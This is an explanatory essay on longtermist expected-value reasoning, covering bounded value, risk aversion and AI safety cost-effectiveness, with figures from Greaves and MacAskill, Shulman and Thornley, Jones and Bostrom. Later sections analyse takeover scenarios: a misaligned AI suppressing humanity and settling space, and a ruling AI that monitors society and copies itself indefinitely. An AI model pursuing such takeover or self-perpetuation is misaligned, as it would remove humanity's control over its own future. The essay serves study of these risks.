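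A donor who instead ignores improbable futures still counts the ordinary one, because humanity's survival is not improbable. Any threshold slightly above one in a million excludes the large future and leaves the gain of 500 lives. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar rule, which sets aside the best and worst extremes of each option except to break ties. Their rule avoids a flaw in the simple one, under which any outcome becomes negligible once someone describes it in enough detail. But it has another flaw, because it treats a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives as no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life.

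Suppose the value of future lives is bounded, so that N lives are worth N ÷ (1 + N/B). This is close to N when N is much smaller than B, and it never exceeds B. The table shows the value of each option under this formula, measured in lives at full value.

| Upper limit B | Survival, ordinary future | Survival, large future | Bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 5 | 0.000005 | 25 |
| 10^15 | 455 | 0.005 | 211 |
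| 10^20 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| None | 500 | 5 × 10^12 | 250 |

The ordinary future of 10^14 lives is enough to beat bed nets if the limit is above about 5 × 10^12 lives. The large future of 10^24 lives adds little unless the limit is near 10^20 or higher.

The bed-net column also shows how a decision can still depend on unlikely cases when value is bounded. With a limit of 10^12, if humanity survives, total value is already so close to the maximum that saving 250 more people adds almost nothing. Nearly all the value of the nets comes from the 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If value has a limit, an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real might be better than one that helps everyone alive only if the past was good, even though the past was almost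 certainly good.

**Risk aversion.** A cautious person might be expected to choose bed nets, but the lost future is the bad outcome here, and risk aversion gives extra weight to bad outcomes. One leading theory, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, replaces the probability of doing at least as well as some outcome with a smaller number. If that number is the square of the probability, the gains become:

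- ordinary future: [(0.9 + 5 × 10^-12)² − 0.9²] × 10^14 ≈ 900 lives
- large future: the same difference × (10^-6)² × 10^30 ≈ 9 million lives

The 10^14 case still holds and becomes stronger. Under this kind of risk aversion, the large future loses most of its value but still dominates, and a large enough number of lives could offset the entire loss. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that such risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism unless value is also bounded.

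Economists more often represent risk aversion by making each additional unit count for less. If value rises with the logarithm of the number of people who ever live, including the 10^11 so far, the large future becomes negligible and bed nets beat the ordinary future by about seven to one. The 10^14 case also fails for a donor who is averse to making no difference personally. If squaring the 5 × 10^-12 probability of making a difference represents that aversion, the expected 500 lives fall to a few billionths of one.

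One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Someone can prefer such an option without deciding how to weigh small probabilities against large benefits. Considered by itself, the donor's choice has no dominant option, since bed nets make it certain that at least 250 people benefit and the alternative doesn't.

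Tarsney proposes an anti-fanatical view that requires people to follow stochastic dominance but otherwise often lets them ignore small probabilities. If nobody knows how much value exists elsewhere in the world, 250 extra lives only slightly raise the chance of reaching any particular total, and a small chance of a huge gain can raise that chance more for every total.

For example, suppose the value elsewhere is independent of the donor's choice, and extreme values become less likely at a constant rate, by a factor of about 2.7 for every S lives further from the middle. The ordinary future alone makes working on survival dominant if:

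- S × (1 − e^(−10^14/S)) > 250 ÷ (5 × 10^-12) = 5 × 10^13
- which requires S to be above about 6 × 10^13 lives

The large future alone would require an S of about 5 × 10^19. The 10^14 case therefore needs much less background uncertainty than the 10^24 case. An S of 6 × 10^13 doesn't seem excessive when nobody knows whether distant galaxies are empty or full of people. But if extreme values became rare as quickly as on a bell curve, neither option would dominate, however wide the curve. Tarsney thinks there is probably enough background uncertainty that even opponents of fanaticism must prioritize reducing existential risk when that has the higher expected value. He calls such cases borderline, because other reasonable estimates give the opposite answer.

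The 10^14 case survives most of these rules in some form, but its initial advantage is only a factor of two and comes from a survey that is already complete. In the earlier comparison, neither further asteroid detection nor spending on health systems beats bed nets if there are only 10^14 future lives. At Tarsney's deliberately low value of p, $1 million would be worth two lives. A donor who excludes the large futures therefore needs good evidence that an action exceeds the break-even change of 2.5 × 10^-12 per $1 million.

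## How are the estimates used in arguments about AI risk?

Arguments for working on AI risk usually split d, the change an action makes in humanity's chance of survival, into two factors. The first, p, is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The second, f, is the share of that chance that the action removes. The action is then worth p × f × N lives, where N is the expected number of future lives.

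Greaves and MacAskill work this through for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that it causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, within a century. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes:

- 0.1% × 1% = 10^-5 for $1 billion
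- 10^-5 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10^-12 for $100
- 10^-12 × 10^24 lives = 10^12 lives for $100

The table extends the calculation from their three estimates of N to some smaller futures described earlier. Bed nets save about 0.025 lives per $100.

| Lives at stake | Number | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10^24 | 1 trillion |
| Low estimate | 10^18 | 1 million |
| Restricted estimate | 10^14 | 100 |
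| Earth, with a constant 20% extinction risk per century | 4 × 10^10 | 0.04 |
| Births remaining if fertility stays low | 3 × 10^10 | 0.03 |
| People alive now | 8 × 10^9 | 0.008 |

On these inputs, AI safety matches bed nets when only 25 billion lives are at stake, whereas the completed asteroid survey needed 50 trillion. The number of future lives therefore matters much less for AI safety than it did for asteroids or pandemics, and the result depends almost entirely on p and f.

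Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for either number. They call a risk of 0.1 per cent highly conservative, because experts tend to put it between 1 and 10 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, spending on AI safety would save 0.08 lives per $100 even if only people alive now counted, about three times as many as spending on bed nets. That estimate is somewhat generous, since many of those people will have died of other causes before the century ends.

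"The Case for Strong Longtermism" offers no survey or experiment to support f, the share of AI risk that $1 billion would remove. It finds AI safety about 5,500 times as cost-effective as its pandemic example, in which $250 billion removes 1 per cent of the risk. A factor of 22 comes from the higher risk from AI, and the other 250 comes from assuming that $1 billion removes the same share of AI risk as $250 billion removes of pandemic risk. The paper was written in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI safety spent less than $30 million a year on it, so the first billion dollars might have gone unusually far. The assumption would be harder to defend for a field that already had plenty of money.

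### Earlier calculations

People had made similar estimates for over a decade. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, gave a talk titled "How much it matters to know what matters", which The New Atlantis reported on. She estimated that donations saved about eight lives per dollar, but warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much because it relied on many simplifications.

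Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate comes to one life per dollar, compared with Salamon's eight. A figure in lives per dollar means little without the N used to calculate it, because similar figures can rest on very different assumptions about how much each dollar lowers the risk. If Salamon's eight lives all belonged to the roughly 7 billion people then alive, each dollar would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 900 million, more than 100,000 times the effect that Greaves and MacAskill assume.

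Another early attempt, the forum post *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*, included a spreadsheet that its author thought supported some conclusions about priorities as long as its uncertainty was less than 10 orders of magnitude. A margin that wide protects against large mistakes in the size of an effect, but not against a mistake about its direction, and some AI safety work could plausibly backfire. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. Better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, because developers might respond by releasing powerful systems sooner.

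### How AI changes the other factors

Superintelligence would change nearly every factor in the estimates, whereas an asteroid that misses Earth leaves the rest of the future as it was. Superintelligence could speed up the development of technology needed to settle space and build digital minds, which Greaves and MacAskill point out would survive interstellar journeys more easily than people would. It might also end other dangers to humanity or create new ones.

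The right N for an argument about AI is therefore the expected number of lives if superintelligence arrives and goes well, which could be much larger than the average over all futures. Suppose a good outcome gives a 1 per cent chance of filling the Solar System with 10^30 digital lives. That possibility alone makes N at least 10^28, ten thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. Their restricted estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds, which is hard to reconcile with a danger that comes from a machine clever enough to take over the world. The resulting figure of 100 lives per $100 is a useful stress test, but few people who take superintelligence seriously would expect a future that limited.

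The effects of getting AI right might also last unusually long. Greaves and MacAskill describe a ruling AI that could monitor all of society and copy itself indefinitely, so its goals might persist as long as civilisation did. This is one answer to the objection that later dangers will soon cancel anything we achieve now. That answer depends on the AI keeping its goals and its control for millions of years, which nobody can test.

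**When the AI settles space.** A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, might kill or permanently suppress humanity and then settle space itself. Greaves and MacAskill note that more resources help with almost any goal, from building temples to making paperclips, and that a large workforce would help too. The workers might be conscious, in which case the future could contain as many lives as if humanity had survived.

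In that case, the loss depends on how good those lives are. If a good future and the AI's future would each contain N lives, and the average life under the AI is worth w times as much as one in the good future, the loss is N × (1 − w). The table uses N = 10^30.

| Lives in the AI's future | w | Loss, in good lives |
|---|---|---|
| No conscious beings | 0 | 10^30 |
| Half as good | 0.5 | 5 × 10^29 |
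| Equally good | 1 | None |
| As bad as the others would be good | −1 | 2 × 10^30 |

In the third row, the total view implies no loss in the long-run future, and the main harm from a takeover is whatever happens to the 8 billion people alive at the time. If w were above 1, the total view would imply that the takeover was an improvement, which many people will regard as a reason to reject the view.

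If machines can be conscious, the good future could be far larger, but it is also more likely that someone benefits from the bad one. A person who is sure that machines can't be conscious avoids the second problem but has to give up most of the lives in the largest estimates. Greaves and MacAskill define a catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction, so their probability p of 0.1 per cent has to be the chance of a takeover that leads to a bad enough future, which is smaller than the chance of any takeover.

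They also consider a human version of the problem. An authoritarian country that developed superintelligence first might use it to dominate the world, and its leader could then pass control to an AI with the same ideology. Humanity would survive, possibly in enormous numbers, so an estimate of extinction risk would not include this outcome.

### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on future generations. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. It relies on the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people will pay for small reductions in risk that save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range starting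 at about $7 million.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for the next century, 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, they get a total of about 17 per cent. This gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then consider a set of precautions against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points:

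- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 of people killed ≈ 0.055 percentage points per person
- 0.055% × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500 lives
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% a year for ten years ≈ $646 billion

About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the precautions would be worth around $517 billion to them alone. If the precautions reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more accurate, and the other inputs were set less cautiously, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

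The reduction in risk is again a judgement. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and consider whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Research on AI safety and governance is a small part of the cost, at up to $10 billion. On the same cautious values, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000, which is about 0.15 per cent of the danger from AI if Ord's estimate is right. This threshold is low, so the conclusion is fairly robust for anyone who thinks the risk is close to Ord's estimate.

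Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its annual income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In the model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. The main inputs are:

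- a 1 per cent risk of extinction if nobody spends anything
- half of that risk that no amount of money can remove
- spending equal to one year's GDP, which removes half of the rest
- a value of $10 million for an average American's remaining life

Jones calculates that people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from AI from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. When he draws the inputs at random from wide ranges 10 million times, the average answer is 8.1 per cent of GDP. People should spend at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs, but nothing in 33.1 per cent, because the risk is too low or spending does too little to reduce it.

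Jones is much more pessimistic than Greaves and MacAskill about how much risk money can remove. With American GDP at about $28 trillion, his baseline implies that removing the first 1 per cent of the risk costs roughly $800 billion, compared with their $1 billion. Using his figure for f and their 0.1 per cent for p, AI safety would save about 0.12 lives per $100 if N were 10^14, still five times as many as bed nets. But N would have to be about 20 trillion for AI safety to match bed nets, so it would no longer do so if fertility were low or there were a high constant risk.

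A third estimate, from *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, falls between the two. It assumes that all extinction risks together total 1 per cent this century, and that spending $1 billion a year for the whole century would remove a hundredth of this risk. If only people alive now are counted, the mean cost is $9,200 per year of life saved. The best global health programmes cost about $100 for the same benefit, by Thorstad's figure, but Shulman and Thornley argue that a common American threshold for medical spending would now exceed $100,000 after adjusting for inflation and growth. Work on existential risk can therefore be good value for a rich country's government but a poor choice for a donor who wants to help as many living people as possible.

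### Can the numbers justify anything?

Shulman and Thornley mainly object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". They want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but an argument based on vast numbers of future lives would also require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Voters wouldn't keep a government in office if it followed this argument. Such a government might cut pensions, medical care and parks, and raise taxes to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might also pay scientists large salaries to stop working on new technologies, "even those that pose only very small risks".

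In Jones's model, the share of GDP that people should spend rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent if they also value one future generation as large as the present one. The table applies the same formula to larger numbers of future people, assuming a world population of 8 billion. The last column replaces his 1 per cent risk with Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 per cent.

| Future people counted | Share of GDP, 1% risk | Share of GDP, 0.1% risk |
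|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0% |
| One generation | 29.5% | 5% |
| 3 × 10^10 | 40% | 17% |
| 10^14 | 93% | 84% |
| 10^24 | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% |

With 10^14 future people and a 1 per cent risk, the average American would have to live on less than $6,000 a year for ten years. Jones doesn't recommend this, and a society that tried it would probably collapse before it made AI any safer. Heavy spending makes sense even for selfish people if the risk is 1 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent the case for it depends entirely on counting people who don't exist yet.

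Defenders of the longtermist argument can reply that a large N doesn't justify everything. N usually cancels out when comparing projects that reduce extinction risk, so anyone who asks for money still has to show that p × f is higher for their project. This is a good reply to the charge that the numbers could support any project, but it doesn't answer the complaint about sacrifice. Once a project is known to reduce the risk slightly, a large enough N will justify almost any sacrifice in the present.

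Another reply is that concern about extinction doesn't have to come from multiplying by the estimated number of future lives. A person might think it especially terrible for one generation to end everything that earlier ones built, and want to make a great effort to avoid it, without thinking that the effort should have no limit. Many ordinary moral views allow this, but they don't provide the precise answers that an expected value calculation does, such as figures for lives per dollar.

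Shulman and Thornley think longtermism should have only a supporting role in government. They propose that governments fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test, and that longtermists try to persuade other citizens to pay voluntarily for things that mainly help future generations. Their main example is a refuge where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Refuges would save very few of the people alive now, who would therefore have little self-interested reason to pay for them. But if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year to build them. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should follow this policy when they lobby privately as well as in public, partly out of respect for what their fellow citizens want.

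"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" claims that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based entirely on the long-run future. The paper's reasoning is that the best measures against AI and pandemic risk already pass the cost-benefit test, and further measures achieve less. For example, if two precautions would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

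This is a strong argument about politics, but "almost as much" can still leave a huge gap when the reduction in risk is multiplied by N, the number of future lives. Suppose the longtermist policy would lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point more than the smaller policy. With 10^14 future lives, that difference amounts to 10 billion expected lives, more than the present population. With 10^24, it amounts to 10^20. Someone who accepts the smaller policy because the difference is negligible has stopped maximising expected lives, or has decided that asking for the larger policy would fail.

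### The case for speed and the case for caution

Bostrom's 2003 estimates can be used to argue for either speed or safety. He concluded that safety should come first, as explained earlier, even though a loss of 10^38 digital lives per century of delay would by itself seem an overwhelming reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sums up that result by saying that very long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal", or best when future generations are counted, if they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

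People who care about the long-run future can still argue for speed if they think delay is dangerous. Jones describes research by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be advanced enough to face high risks but too poor to spend enough on safety. Faster growth could then shorten the dangerous period. A large estimate of the number of future lives can't settle this disagreement, because it magnifies the possible harm and benefit of delay equally.

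In the same 2026 paper, Bostrom makes a case for moving fairly fast without using future generations. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when:

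- (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40
- x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Both figures are the risk at which launching now and never launching would give the same life expectancy. They don't show that a slightly lower risk is acceptable, because waiting is usually also an option. In Bostrom's fuller model, safety research reduces the risk over time, and the best delay is usually no more than a few years unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it.

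The same model can show how the best time to launch changes when future generations count. Let h be the yearly chance of losing what one cares about before launch, k the yearly chance of losing it after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the AI risk. The best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to (h − k) ÷ (r + h). For people alive now, h is their ordinary risk of death, about 2.5 per cent a year. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, h is the much smaller chance of extinction from causes other than AI. The table assumes that r is 10 per cent a year and that a successful launch practically ends the risk of extinction.

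| What counts | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive now | 19% | 3 to 4 months | 9 years |
| Humanity's future, with other risks of 0.1% a year | 1% | 30 years | 39 years |
| Humanity's future, with other risks of 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 53 years | 62 years |

If safety research reduced the risk by only 1 per cent a year, people alive now would do best to launch immediately at a 20 per cent risk, while in the last row the best choice would be to wait 300 years. The last two rows depend on whether future lives count at all, but once the future is very long, its exact size makes almost no difference to them.

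If the risk is high and falling, the case for AI developers to proceed cautiously holds even when future generations are ignored, but the case for a delay of several decades usually depends on counting them. Present people have something to lose by waiting, whereas both present and future people would want more spending on safety and would disagree only about the amount. The model also assumes that safety research continues at the same rate throughout a pause, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

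Bostrom's favoured strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Haggstrom calls this accelerationism, "a position that, given the present circumstances, I find abhorrent", and makes the same charge against a paper by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Bostrom defends himself partly by narrowing his claim. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to cover the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, but left it for later work that might never appear. He adds in the discussion of the paper that he wouldn't endorse the restriction to existing people all things considered, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

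Readers who use the paper to argue for speed without mentioning this restriction leave out the assumption that the argument mostly depends on. Answering the paper with Bostrom's own figure of 10^58 future lives changes the moral question and doesn't show a mistake in his arithmetic.

### A public appeal without future lives

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing or steering automated AI development. Their reasons concern the present. In the passage Fortune (2026) quotes, they write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They also argue that society may need time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, and that competition discourages any company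 or country from slowing down alone.

None of these reasons requires an estimate of how many people will ever live. This fits Shulman and Thornley's advice to base the political case on the interests of living citizens. But it is weak evidence of what the signatories privately believe, because including disputed philosophy in a short letter would make it harder to unite more than a thousand people.

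The letter's request is modest. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and the blogger thezvi strongly endorses it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as preparation for future coordination. People who disagree about the value of future lives could support the request. A longtermist might want the tools to coordinate a pause of several decades, but Bostrom's brief pause before deployment would need them too, because a developer that stopped alone could lose its place to a less careful competitor.
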